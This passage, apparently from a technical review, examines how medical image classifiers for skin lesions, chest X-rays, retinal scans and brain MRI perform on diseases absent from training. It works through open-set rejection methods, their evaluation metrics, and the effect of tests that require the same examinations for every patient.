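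Eighteen dermatologists rated 1,269 of the test images in batches of 30 and classified 26% of the unknown images correctly. They would have known eczema or a scar from their own practice, so their difficulty was deciding from an image alone that none of the eight labels fitted. The best program missed nearly every unknown image, but it still got more of each batch right, 19 images out of 30 compared with the dermatologists' 16, because it was much better than they were on several of the known classes.

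The top 25 programs misclassified 47.1% of the unknown images as malignant: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. They made the same mistake with 12% of moles and about a fifth of benign keratoses, two harmless conditions they had been trained on. Combalia's group suspects that colour is the cause, because basal cell carcinomas are pink and so are most scars and inflamed patches. The programs labelled 44% of the scars as basal cell carcinoma.

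Combalia and colleagues warn that such errors would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. This would happen if doctors acted on the program's answer alone, and the number of biopsies would depend on how many patients with scars and eczema had their skin imaged.

### Separating unknown diseases from unfamiliar images

The medians over all entries show that unknown diseases account for less than half of the fall from 82.0% to 58.8%. The median balanced accuracy was 0.68 on the Vienna images, 0.49 on the Barcelona images from the eight known classes, and 0.42 on the Barcelona images with the ninth group included.

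The last step is close to what the formula for balanced accuracy predicts. With a balanced accuracy of 0.49 on the eight known classes and a recall of 0.01 on the ninth group (the median entry's figure), the result is (8 × 0.49 + 0.01) ÷ 9 = 0.44. Any program that never predicts the ninth group loses a ninth of its score, however well it classifies the other eight. The remaining 0.02 is small enough to come from rounding and from taking medians over very different programs.

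So the unknown diseases account for about 7 of the 26 points between 0.68 and 0.42, and the change of image source accounts for the other 19. The Vienna curators had centred and cropped their images around the lesion and corrected the colours of some, while many of the Barcelona images were uncropped and some showed lesions in awkward places. The medians don't separate the effect of the framing from that of harder lesions.

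The split is less certain for the best program, because the article doesn't make clear whether the 58.8% includes the unknown images. If it does, the program's balanced accuracy on the known classes in Barcelona was about 66%, and the source of the images accounts for 16 points of the drop. If it doesn't, the source accounts for all 23 points.

The winning team, Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), described their program in *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*. They first tested it by cross-validation, dividing the training images into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. Its balanced accuracy was 72.5% over the eight known classes, compared with 63.6% over the nine groups in the official test. Given a recall of 1.6% for the extra group, the formula implies a balanced accuracy of about 71% for the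 eight known classes on the official test. Nearly eight of the nine points lost therefore came from the extra group, and the program was about as accurate on the known diseases as it had been in cross-validation.

They had tried to prepare for the unknown group by collecting 353 web images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other harmless conditions, and training the program to put them in a ninth class. A second version also used each patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion. With those details, balanced accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.2% in cross-validation but fell from 63.6% to 63.4% on the official test.

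Gessert and colleagues suggest that the unknown class explains the missing improvement. The web images came without patient details, so the program seems to have learned that missing details meant "unknown". Its AUC for separating unknown images from the rest fell from 0.775 to 0.612. But this flaw can explain little of the missing improvement, because the first version recognised only 1.6% of the unknown images. Losing all of them would lower the score by 1.6 ÷ 9, or about 0.2 points.

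### A test where unknown diseases hardly mattered

Han, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis*, got a very different result with ordinary photographs of skin growths. Their program had trained on 178 classes, and none of its training images came from the Seoul hospital that supplied the test. The test had 10,426 growths, and biopsies had shown that 1,222 of them were malignant. The program had never trained on five of the 43 conditions in the test, which were four cancers (Kaposi sarcoma, angiosarcoma, Merkel cell carcinoma and dermatofibrosarcoma protuberans) and Spitz nevus, a benign mole.

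The researchers measured the AUC for telling malignant growths from benign ones, then changed which cases they counted.

| Cases counted | Number | AUC for malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the untrained conditions and six very rare ones | 10,315 | 0.870 |
| Main test | 10,426 | 0.863 |
| With poor photographs and growths nobody could locate | 11,242 | 0.861 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the test had too few cases of untrained diseases to show that the program coped well with them. The five untrained conditions accounted for 85 cases, under 1% of the test, and 68 of those were cancers, or 5.6% of all the cancers. Even if the program had ranked those 68 at random, the AUC would have fallen only to about 0.85.

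The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well the program ranked the unfamiliar cancers. The overall AUC is an average of the AUCs for each subgroup of cancers, weighted by size, so if 94.4% of the cancers have an AUC of 0.870 and the total is 0.863, the other 5.6% must have an AUC of about 0.74. Rounding and the few benign cases that also changed could move that estimate by several hundredths. The program probably did rank unfamiliar cancers worse than familiar ones, but there were too few of them to lower the overall AUC much.

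The program did better than chance on these diseases because its malignancy score can be right even when its diagnosis is wrong. The score adds the program's probabilities for the cancers it was trained on to a fifth of its probabilities for actinic keratosis and ulcers. A Merkel cell carcinoma therefore gets a high score if it looks like any of those cancers, even though the program is bound to misname it.

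A larger group, 816 cases, had poor photographs or growths that nobody could locate. In 750 of them, the photographs and medical records did not show which spot the doctor had biopsied. Of those 750, 497 were epidermal cysts and only 26 were malignant, so most were counted as benign in the comparison. They made up about 8% of the benign cases, so the classifier would have had to rank them very badly to change the AUC much.

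Han and colleagues also varied the list of answers the program could give, which most studies hold fixed. They tested whether it could name the exact condition in the 10,315 cases, which covered 32 conditions. The program could choose any of its 178 classes, which included all 32. The correct condition was among its first three answers in 71.2% of cases, compared with 78.7% for the doctors who had examined the patients in person. The researchers then removed the classes that did not occur in the test, one at a time. The program's accuracy rose as the list got shorter, and with only the 32 left, its three-answer accuracy was higher than the doctors'.

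The patients and the program's training had not changed. A program that may only answer with conditions in the test can't mistake a skin cancer for a condition outside it, such as prurigo nodularis, an itchy condition that also forms lumps. A closed-set test can therefore overstate the accuracy of a program with few classes in two ways. It leaves out patients whose conditions the program has no class for, and it rules out wrong answers that a longer list would allow. Adding classes lets the program identify more conditions but also makes it more likely to confuse one with another. Han's group expects accuracy in practice to be lower still, because clinics see more than 178 conditions.

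### What each measure does with an unknown case

The skin studies disagree partly because they counted different things. In the ISIC test, 2,047 of the 8,238 images, about a quarter, belonged to the unknown group. A program that never rejects an image therefore can't exceed about 75% in plain accuracy. The same images count for only a ninth of the score under balanced accuracy.

That weighting also affects what a competitor should do. With eight known classes and one unknown group, a program that loses one point of average recall on the known classes has to gain eight points of recall on the unknown group to break even. The winner hardly ever answered "unknown". This was a reasonable strategy for the competition, but it may be a poor way to advise a patient whose disease is outside the eight classes, such as eczema.

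Average AUC shows the problem less clearly. Gessert's group reports an AUC for each class, which measures how well the program's score for that class separates its images from all the others. The eight known classes average 0.941, and adding the unknown class, at 0.775, lowers the average only to 0.923. Balanced accuracy, for the same program on the same images, falls by nearly eight points. The two measures differ because AUC depends only on how a class's score ranks the images. The score for "unknown" tended to be higher for unknown images than for known ones, but it was almost never the highest of an image's nine scores, so the program assigned the unknown images to known classes instead.

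Unknown diseases can also lower a malignancy AUC like Han's. In Han's test, only 17 of the 9,204 cases were benign conditions that the classifier hadn't been trained on. In the ISIC test, the unknown group was mostly benign and would have made up about 35% of the non-malignant images, and the leading programs called nearly half of the group malignant. Adding it would probably have noticeably lowered a malignancy AUC on that test.

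### How recent papers treat the unknown images

Researchers still use the ISIC 2019 images, and some now leave the ninth group out. In *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026) built a program for the eight known classes. They removed the 2,047 unknown images from the official test and reported a balanced accuracy of 0.650 on the other 6,191. This score is a valid measure of how well the program separates the eight classes. They also compare it with the 2019 winner's 0.636 and conclude that their method is at least on par, while warning that the two tests differ.

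Testing on eight classes instead of nine changes the scores enough to reverse the result. On the eight known classes, the winner's balanced accuracy was about 0.71, compared with 0.650 for the new program. If the new program had been tested on all nine classes, with no way to reject an image, it would have scored 0.650 × 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.58.

Ma, Han and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, kept the unknown images. Their program answers "unknown" whenever its highest probability for a known class is below 0.6, and they report a balanced accuracy of 0.754 on the official test. This figure can't be compared directly with the winner's 0.636 because they define balanced accuracy differently. They average the sensitivity and specificity for each class, then average the results over the nine classes. A program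 that never answers "unknown" has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100% for the unknown class, so it scores 50% on that class under their definition, compared with 0% under the challenge's.

The 75.4% average of sensitivity and specificity can be converted to average sensitivity, which the challenge calls balanced accuracy. The program's plain accuracy was 70.2%, so it got 29.8% of the images wrong, and each wrong answer is a false positive for exactly one class. Spread over nine classes, these false positives leave an average specificity of 95% to 97%, so the average sensitivity has to be about 55%.

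| Program | Images scored | Reported balanced accuracy | Eight known classes, challenge's measure | All nine groups, challenge's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gessert and colleagues (2019 winner) | 8,238 | 0.636 | about 0.71 | 0.636 |
| Alptekin and colleagues | 6,191 | 0.650 | 0.650 | about 0.58 |
| Ma and colleagues | 8,238 | 0.754 | 0.63 at most | about 0.55 |

On the challenge's own measure, the three rank in the reverse order of their reported figures. The figures behind the last row are hard to reconcile, since Ma and colleagues also give a plain accuracy of only 48.5% for their original model on validation images with no unknown class. Although they give the unknown group serious attention, the headline figures in their abstract, an average AUC of 0.961 and a balanced accuracy of 0.843, are closed-set results from an improved model on those same validation images.

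Other researchers don't use the official test. *MelanomaNet* (2025) reports an accuracy of 85.6% on 3,800 images set aside from the training collection, where no unknown class can appear. *GSARC* also uses a split of the training images and drops one of the eight known classes, vascular lesions, to match an earlier experiment. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* describes images labelled unknown as "not suitable for classification" and excludes them. These papers are too few to show how common the practice is.

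Repeated lesions are a more likely reason for the high scores on the training collection than the absence of the unknown group. When Alptekin and colleagues tested their method on a fifth of the training images, its F1, averaged over the classes, was 0.914. On the official test, with the unknown images removed, it was 0.657. Some training images had no lesion identifier, so two pictures of the same lesion could be split between their training and test sets. Gessert's group kept all pictures of a lesion together, and its program scored only about a point lower on the known classes in the official test. The two programs also differ in other ways, which could account for some of the gap.

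### Unseen findings on chest X-rays

The same problem is larger for chest X-rays. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, while the competition it describes, the predecessor of the 2026 challenge, had labels for 45.

A short list of labels also affects what counts as healthy. The hospital collection behind the 2024 competition originally had 14 labels, including "No Finding", which meant that none of the others applied. When the organisers of an earlier round extended the list to 26, an image marked "No Finding" could show one of the 12 additions. A program trained on the old labels would have learned to treat some of those diseases as normal. For 2024 the organisers replaced the label with "Normal", which they gave only when the radiologist's report mentioned no disease or abnormality of the heart or lungs.

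The programs were trained on 40 findings and tested on five others: bulla (an air pocket in the lung), cardiomyopathy, osteopenia, scoliosis and abnormalities of the hilum, where vessels and airways enter the lung. The programs received the names of these five findings and had to identify the images that showed them. Most of the leading entries compared the image with a written description. As in 2026, the programs did not have to reject anything.

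The main score was mean average precision. For each finding, the program's scores rank the images from highest to lowest. At each image that has the finding, precision is the share of images up to and including that one that have it, and average precision is the mean of those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of images that have the finding. The best scores were 0.281 over the 40 known findings and 0.129 over the five unseen ones. They came from different teams, whose average AUCs were 0.847 and 0.741 respectively.

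The best teams also scored poorly on findings that had training labels but appeared in fewer than 1% of the training images, averaging 0.136, barely above the result for the unseen findings. This is partly because average precision tends to be low for anything rare. A longer list of labels lowered the average here too, from about 0.37 on the 26 older labels to 0.28 on all 40 for the leading entries. Each finding gets its own yes or no, so the extra classes did not compete with the right answer as they did in Han's study. The average fell because the added findings were rare and difficult.

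In the 2026 round, Dong and colleagues report a best score of 0.585 over 30 known findings and 0.432 over six unseen ones. The best score on unseen findings in 2024 was 0.129, but most of the comparison between the two years is meaningless because of what the test sets contained. In the 2026 test of unseen findings, 71% of the images showed scoliosis. Based on the published counts, a random ranking on that test would score about 0.17, which is higher than the best score of 2024.

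Some of the individual results are still impressive. Goitre and bulla each appeared in 9% of the images, and the winning program reached an average precision of 0.62 for goitre and 0.64 for bulla without training on any labelled examples of either. For infarction, which appeared in only three test images, it scored 0.02.

The best AUC was 0.93 for the known findings and 0.81 for the unseen ones. The winning team used a separate model for each task, so the gap does not measure how much one model's performance drops on new diseases. The controls also differed, because the test of known findings included normal X-rays, while every control in the other test had a different one of the six findings. As the tuberculosis comparison showed, a disease can be much harder to distinguish from other diseases than from health, so the choice of controls, rather than the lack of labels, may explain some of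 the gap.

An AUC of 0.81 is also a poor guide to what the program would show a doctor. At the fixed threshold, the winning program detected an average of 10% of the cases of each unseen finding. The second-placed team's program ranked the images less well, with an AUC of 0.67, but detected 49%. A team can normally adjust a threshold using labelled cases, but there are none for a finding that nobody has labelled.

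## Whether a classifier can recognise that a case is unknown to it

The programs in the 2019 skin challenge could answer "none of the eight" but rarely did. To reject an unfamiliar disease, a program needs a score that is high for known cases and low for unknown ones. The probabilities that most networks produce are a poor basis for this score.

### Softmax and the confidence threshold

Before giving an answer, a network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each known class. Softmax turns the logits v₁ to v_N into probabilities:

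P(class j) = exp(vⱼ) ÷ [exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(v_N)]

The softmax denominator sums over only the known classes, so no probability is left for an unknown one. If the logits for pneumonia, heart failure and normal are 12, 11 and 10, softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A case with weak evidence for every class can therefore get the same probabilities as a case with strong evidence.

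The simplest way to reject an unknown case is to withhold the answer when the highest probability is below, say, 60%. This works when an unfamiliar image leaves the probability spread over several classes, which according to *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* happens for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* describes a severe failure in a classifier trained to name the instruments in gallbladder operations. When it answered "grasper" on familiar operations, its average probability was 79%. When it gave the same answer on robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, which it had never seen, the average was 94%.

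Vaze and colleagues apply the threshold to the highest logit instead, which preserves the difference between a 12 and a 2.

Researchers usually compare such scores by the area under the ROC curve for separating known cases from unknown ones. Below, AUROC refers to this measure, and AUC refers to the same measure for separating diseased from non-diseased cases.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, the method that *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* introduced, adds an "unknown" class to a network that has already finished training:

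1. For each known class, take the training images that the network classified correctly and average their logits. The average is the centre of the class.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the centre and keep the largest distances (20 of them in the original experiments).
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to those distances. The curve converts any distance into a probability that a case so far out does not belong to the class.
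4. For a new image, reduce the logits of the ten highest-ranked classes. The farther the image lies from a class's centre, the larger the reduction.
5. Add up the reductions and use the total as the logit for "unknown". Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

Suppose the logits for pneumonia, heart failure and normal are 6, 3 and 1, so that softmax gives pneumonia 95%. The image lies far from the centre of the pneumonia class, and the fitted curve gives a 70% probability that it doesn't belong to that class. OpenMax cuts the logit for pneumonia from 6 to 1.8 and moves the other 4.2 to "unknown". If the other two logits stay as they are, the new probabilities are 70% for unknown, 21% for heart failure, 6% for pneumonia and 3% for normal.

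The original test of OpenMax used 80,000 images: 50,000 of known kinds of object, 15,000 of unknown kinds, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which were computer-generated to get high softmax probabilities despite looking like nothing recognisable. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a threshold on softmax did. But clinics don't receive fooling images. Many unfamiliar diseases are fine-grained variants of known ones, and according to the paper's supplement, OpenMax will probably not reject unknown classes of that kind.

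### Distance from the training cases

OpenMax measures distances between logits. Other methods measure them one step earlier, between the features, the several hundred numbers from which the network computes its logits. The best-known is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the features of the training cases vary. With a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the average: if pneumonia cases average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a case at 16 is three away. With many features,

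distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the new case's list of features, μ is the average for the class and Σ is a table of how the features vary together. The program rejects a case if it is too far from every known class.

With 512 features, Σ has 262,144 entries, and estimating them takes a lot of data. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tried the method on photographs of skin conditions. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.72 for the highest softmax probability. They think some of their conditions had too few cases for a reliable estimate.

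### Training on some of the outliers

Roy and colleagues got better results by showing the network some rare conditions during training. Their 14,427 cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each became the known classes, and the other 199 were "outliers". The researchers divided the outliers so that no condition appeared in more than one set.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
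|---|---|---|---|
| Known conditions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Known cases | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Outlier conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Outlier cases | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

The network has 94 outputs, one for each of the 26 known conditions and one for each of the 68 outlier conditions used in training. Softmax spreads the probability over all 94, and the "unknown" score is the total for the 68 outliers. No test case has any of those 68 conditions, so the method relies on an unfamiliar rash looking more like some mixture of them than like the known conditions.

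During training, the network minimises

loss = −log P(correct condition) − 0.1 × log P(correct group)

where the two groups are known conditions and outliers. The second term gives the network partial credit for placing a case among the outliers even if it picks the wrong one.

With a single "other" class for all the training outliers, the AUROC was 0.756. Giving each outlier condition its own output raised it to 0.783, and adding the second term raised it to 0.794. Averaging five differently trained networks brought it to 0.83.

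The AUROC also rose with the number of outlier conditions used in training, from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. The number of outlier cases rose at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The researchers used the 66 validation conditions to choose settings and decide which version of each network to keep, so only the 65 test conditions were fully unknown.

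### A good AUROC without a usable threshold

An AUROC of 0.83 summarises performance across all thresholds, but a clinic has to pick one. Researchers therefore also report the false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity, which has two definitions. Ge and Wang set the threshold to accept 95% of known cases and report the share of unknown cases that are wrongly accepted. Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, set it to flag 95% of unknown cases and report the share of known cases that the program wrongly flags.

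If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the two definitions give the same number:

false-positive rate = Φ(1.645 − √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off 5% of a bell curve. The last column below applies the formula to 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have an unknown condition. This 20% is roughly the share of rare conditions in the collection Google used.

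| AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% sensitivity | Unknown patients given a diagnosis, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% | 135 |
| 0.83 | 62% | 123 |
| 0.90 | 43% | 87 |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 10 |

Roy and colleagues report that Google's best system, with an AUROC of 0.83, accepts 61.4% of unknown cases when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones, almost exactly what the formula predicts. At that threshold, 123 of the 200 patients with unknown conditions get a wrong diagnosis. If the threshold is set to refer 95% of unknown cases instead, only ten of those patients get a wrong diagnosis, but the program also refers 493 of the 800 patients with known conditions. Accepting 95% of known cases while referring 95% of unknown ones would require an AUROC of 0.99.

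Whether rejection is still worthwhile depends on the penalty for each mistake. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy and Ren, 2022) assigns one penalty point to any wrong diagnosis and half a point to referring a patient with a known condition. The system named 76% of the known cases correctly. If it is equally likely to misname the known cases it accepts and those it refers, the total penalty for the 1,000 patients is 390 points with no rejection and 400 if the system refers everyone. The total is 323 at the threshold that accepts 95% of known cases and 329 at the one that catches 95% of unknown cases. Both thresholds reduce the no-rejection total by about a sixth, but the first sends 117 patients to a dermatologist and the second sends 683.

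Developers can set the first of these thresholds using only known cases, but setting the second requires a sample of unknown cases that resembles the ones the clinic will see.

AUROC and the false-positive rate don't measure whether the program names known cases correctly, but the open-set classification rate (OSCR) does. It is the area under a curve that plots, as the threshold moves, the share of known cases the program both accepts and names correctly against the share of unknown cases it accepts. This equals the share of known-unknown pairs in which the known case scores higher and is named correctly, so the OSCR can't exceed either the AUROC or the accuracy on known classes.

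Liu, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Learning Large Margin Sparse Embeddings for Open Set Medical Diagnosis*, tested an ordinary classifier on retinal scans. The known classes were healthy eyes and one of three diseases, and the other two diseases were unknown. The classifier was 94.3% accurate on the known classes, but its AUROC for separating known from unknown cases was 0.641. Its OSCR, which also takes into account whether known cases are classified correctly, was 0.628.

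The last two figures are close because the classifier misnamed only 5.7% of known scans, and those scans contributed just 0.013 to the AUROC. So when a misnamed known scan was paired with an unknown scan, the misnamed scan had the higher confidence score in roughly 23% of pairs. The classifier was usually less confident when it misnamed a known scan than when it was given a scan of a disease outside its list.

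### Is a good closed-set classifier all you need?

Vaze and colleagues put this question in the title of their 2021 paper, and their theoretical argument for "yes" runs as follows:

1. With unlimited data, the usual training objectives produce a perfectly calibrated classifier. Of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%, it gets 80% right.
2. A classifier that makes fewer errors on test cases is probably closer to that ideal, so its confidence is a better guide to whether it is right.
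3. Low confidence can serve as a sign that a case belongs to no known class.
4. A classifier that is more accurate on known classes should therefore be better at detecting unknown ones.

The inference from known to unknown cases is weak because calibration here covers only cases from known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on pneumonia, heart failure and normal X-rays and still give every collapsed lung a 99% probability of pneumonia, since the calculation includes no collapsed lungs. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs experimental support.

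Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tended to be better at separating known from unknown cases, as measured by AUROC. Over several methods and datasets of small images, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. For large classifiers of everyday objects, it was 0.88 when the unknown objects resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. They also improved the training of a classifier that used the standard baseline score, the highest softmax probability. On one benchmark, this raised its AUROC from 0.577 to 0.827, and using the highest logit instead raised it to 0.830. The best published result from a specialised method had been 0.793.

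This is good evidence that the more accurate of two classifiers for the same task is usually better at rejecting unknown cases, but weaker evidence that an accurate classifier rejects them well. Their classifier of car models was 97% accurate, but its OSCR was 0.81 when the unknown cars resembled the known ones.

Some medical results fit the claim that classifiers that are better at naming known classes are also better at detecting unknown ones. Across the six methods that Liu and colleagues compared on retinal scans, accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 96.8% and AUROC from 0.64 to 0.79, and the correlation between the two was 0.92. In Ge and Wang's tests, a chest X-ray program was poor at naming known findings and also poor at detecting unseen ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60.

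Other results show rejection improving without any gain in accuracy. On blood cells, Liu's group raised the AUROC from 0.847 to 0.886 while accuracy stayed at 98.3%. In one of Google's comparisons, replacing the single "other" class with separate outputs raised the AUROC from 0.752 to 0.772 even though accuracy on known conditions fell from 74% to 69%. (Google's networks trained on outlier conditions, which Vaze's comparison excluded.)

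*OpenMIBOOD* isolates the scoring rule better than any of these. Its designers trained one classifier for each of three tasks, which were spotting dividing cells in tumour tissue, naming surgical instruments and recognising Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. They then applied 24 rejection methods to the same classifiers. These are average AUROCs on the unknowns closest to the training data:

| Rejection score | Average AUROC |
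|---|---|
| Highest logit | 0.487 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.532 |
| OpenMax | 0.571 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last feature layer | 0.786 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.961 |

Accuracy on the known classes is the same in every row, so the differences come only from the scoring rule. The highest logit, which Vaze's group recommends, did no better than chance. But *OpenMIBOOD* did not test whether a more accurate classifier would have raised these scores, so the correlation between accuracy and the ability to recognise unknown cases could still hold on medical images.

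The score of 0.961 overstates how well the method recognises unknown cases. The method sets the weight of each layer using a sample that includes unknown images, and the early layers respond to basic properties such as colour and edges. It recognised tumours from another species, scanner and hospital as unknown almost perfectly, but did much worse on a different human tumour from the same scanner and hospital as the training data. It seems to have detected mainly the source of the image.

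Models that match images with written descriptions also have trouble recognising unknown cases. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested an eye model called FLAIR. The known classes were healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy, on which its AUC was 0.943, and the unknown diseases were glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. When the highest matching score was used to separate known from unknown cases, the AUROC was 0.403, so the unknown diseases usually scored higher than the known classes. With more detailed descriptions and some training on labelled examples of the known classes, the best AUROC was 0.741.

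Improving the classifier is a sensible first step, but the evidence that this is enough comes mostly from photographs of everyday objects, so "all you need" is too strong a claim for medicine. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues pointed out in November 2026 that researchers still evaluate open-set methods primarily on such images.

### Near and far unknowns

Researchers call unknown cases "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" if they don't, but they define the boundary differently. Lotfi and colleagues tested a method that estimates how probable a case's features are, given the training cases. In their first experiment, the known classes were abdominal organs on horizontal CT slices. The AUROC was 1.00 on far unknowns, such as skin images and blood cells, and averaged 0.90 on near ones.

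Those near unknowns were CT slices cut in two other directions, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.86, and chest X-rays, with 0.99 and 0.98. None was an unseen disease, so the second experiment is a better guide to unfamiliar diseases. Its classifier was trained to distinguish two grades of brain tumour on MRI. The AUROC was again 1.00 on scans of the abdomen and spine, but it averaged 0.68 on brains without these tumours: 0.85 for multiple sclerosis, 0.67 after epilepsy surgery, 0.63 for healthy brains and 0.59 for strokes. Flagging 95% of these brains as unknown would mean also flagging an average of 73% of the tumour scans.

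In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by withholding classes from the same dataset as the known ones. Over six datasets, their method averaged 0.83 on the withheld classes and 0.94 on images from other datasets.

| Known classes | AUROC, unseen conditions | AUROC, other body parts or kinds of image |
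|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours on MRI (Lotfi and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average of six datasets (Abdi and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Skin conditions, OLTR method (Ge and Wang) | 0.62–0.74 | 0.79–0.91 |
| Chest X-ray findings, OpenMax (Ge and Wang) | 0.56–0.59 | 0.15–0.27 |

The last row reverses the usual order. Ge and Wang's chest X-ray program was far more confident about photographs of skin and retinas than about chest X-rays. They suggest that it had learned to ignore colour because colour doesn't help to tell lung diseases apart. Abdi's group also found a reversal on its COVID-19 dataset, with 0.89 for the withheld class and 0.71 for other datasets. With one set of descriptions, a medical model in Ju and colleagues' tests had an AUROC of just 0.13 against everyday photographs.

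Unknown cases that differ greatly from the training images are usually easier to recognise, but a developer can't assume this. A simple check for colour would have stopped the skin and retina photographs before they reached the X-ray classifier, but no such check exists for an unfamiliar lung disease.

### Who chooses the unknowns

Google's researchers chose their unknown conditions by rarity, with a cut-off of 100 cases. Liu and colleagues knew that the choice of unknown classes affects the result, so they divided the classes at random several times, always keeping healthy eyes among the known ones. Ge and Wang's tests on retinal diseases show that the effect can be large. One method had an AUROC of 0.45 with two unknown diseases, 0.67 with five and 0.43 with nine, so the number of unknown diseases alone can't explain the differences.

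Some tests define "unknown" in ways that have little to do with disease. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) withholds four of the eight cell types in a collection of normal blood cells. *OpenMIBOOD* counts images of dividing cells as unknown if they come from a different type of tumour, so a classifier that correctly labels one "dividing cell" loses marks for not rejecting it.

When the unknown cases come from a different collection, they may also differ from the known cases in how they were scanned or processed. *CLASP* (2026) uses healthy brains from one collection as its known cases and brains with tumours from another as its unknown ones, so a method could separate them by detecting those differences without responding to the tumours.

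It is also getting harder to say what was missing from a model's training data. Vaze and colleagues avoided the usual pre-trained networks for their bird, car and aircraft tests because the pre-training images included some of the classes they wanted to withhold. In Ju's tests, a disease counts as unknown if it is missing from the list of descriptions the model chooses from, even though it may have appeared in the images and captions used to train the model.

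Withholding a condition from training simulates one situation reasonably well, in which a patient comes to a familiar clinic with a rare disease that doctors already recognise. Google's 65 test conditions came from the same 17 sites as the training cases, and dermatologists had diagnosed them all. Roy and colleagues note that the test may be harder than real use, because some patients in practice would have one of the 68 outlier conditions that the network trained on.

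A disease that is new to medicine may spread first in places that supplied no training data, so the images could differ from the training images in ways besides the disease itself. Until the disease has a name, doctors may record it as something familiar, such as pneumonia. If they do, a classifier trained on data from those months would be trained to call the new disease pneumonia, and that answer would count as correct on a test set from the same period.

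## Tests that require the same examination for every patient

Researchers can test a chest X-ray classifier only on people who have had a chest X-ray. Papers often call this a single-modality test, where a modality is one kind of input, such as an MRI scan, a blood test or a doctor's notes. The term covers two separate effects on the AUC. With only one input, the classifier has less information about each patient, which usually lowers its AUC. The test also excludes everyone who lacks that input, which can raise or lower the AUC, depending on who they are.

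Multimodal classifiers combine several inputs, and those that need all of them require a complete-case test set.

Researchers can measure the effect of losing an input by hiding that input from the classifier and testing it on the same patients. They can separately measure the effect of patient selection by keeping the inputs the same and removing patients who never had some other examination.

### Fewer inputs, same patients

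In *CoPoE*, An and Jang (2026) tested a classifier on the same people while varying which inputs it received. The classifier labels people as cognitively normal or as having mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. It can use an MRI scan, genetic data, laboratory measurements of spinal fluid, and clinical records such as medical history and vital signs. The inputs exclude memory test scores, which would nearly reveal the diagnosis. The data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large research cohort. All 200 people in the test set had all four inputs, and An and Jang ran the classifier on them with each of the 15 possible combinations.

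The AUC was 0.858 with all four inputs and averaged 0.778 over the 15 combinations, which include the full set. The 14 incomplete combinations therefore averaged about 0.772, so hiding inputs lowered the AUC by about 0.086 on average for the same people with the same diagnoses.

*Incremental Value and Cross-Center Validation of Pretreatment Tri-Modal Ultrasound Deep Learning* describes a program that predicts whether chemotherapy before surgery will clear a breast tumour. Its AUC on patients from outside hospitals was 0.919 with three kinds of ultrasound. When the researchers retrained it without one kind, the AUC fell to 0.864 without contrast-enhanced images, 0.879 without ordinary greyscale images and 0.895 without colour Doppler images, which show blood flow. They also trained a version with a second copy of the greyscale image in place of the Doppler image. Its AUC was 0.898, so the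 loss came from the missing information, not from a smaller network.

An extra input doesn't always help much. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) reports that adding scans and gene-activity data to clinical data, which already included tumour stage, gave small, inconsistent improvements for patients with lung or kidney cancer. When the researchers removed the staging variables, the other inputs made up for part of the loss.

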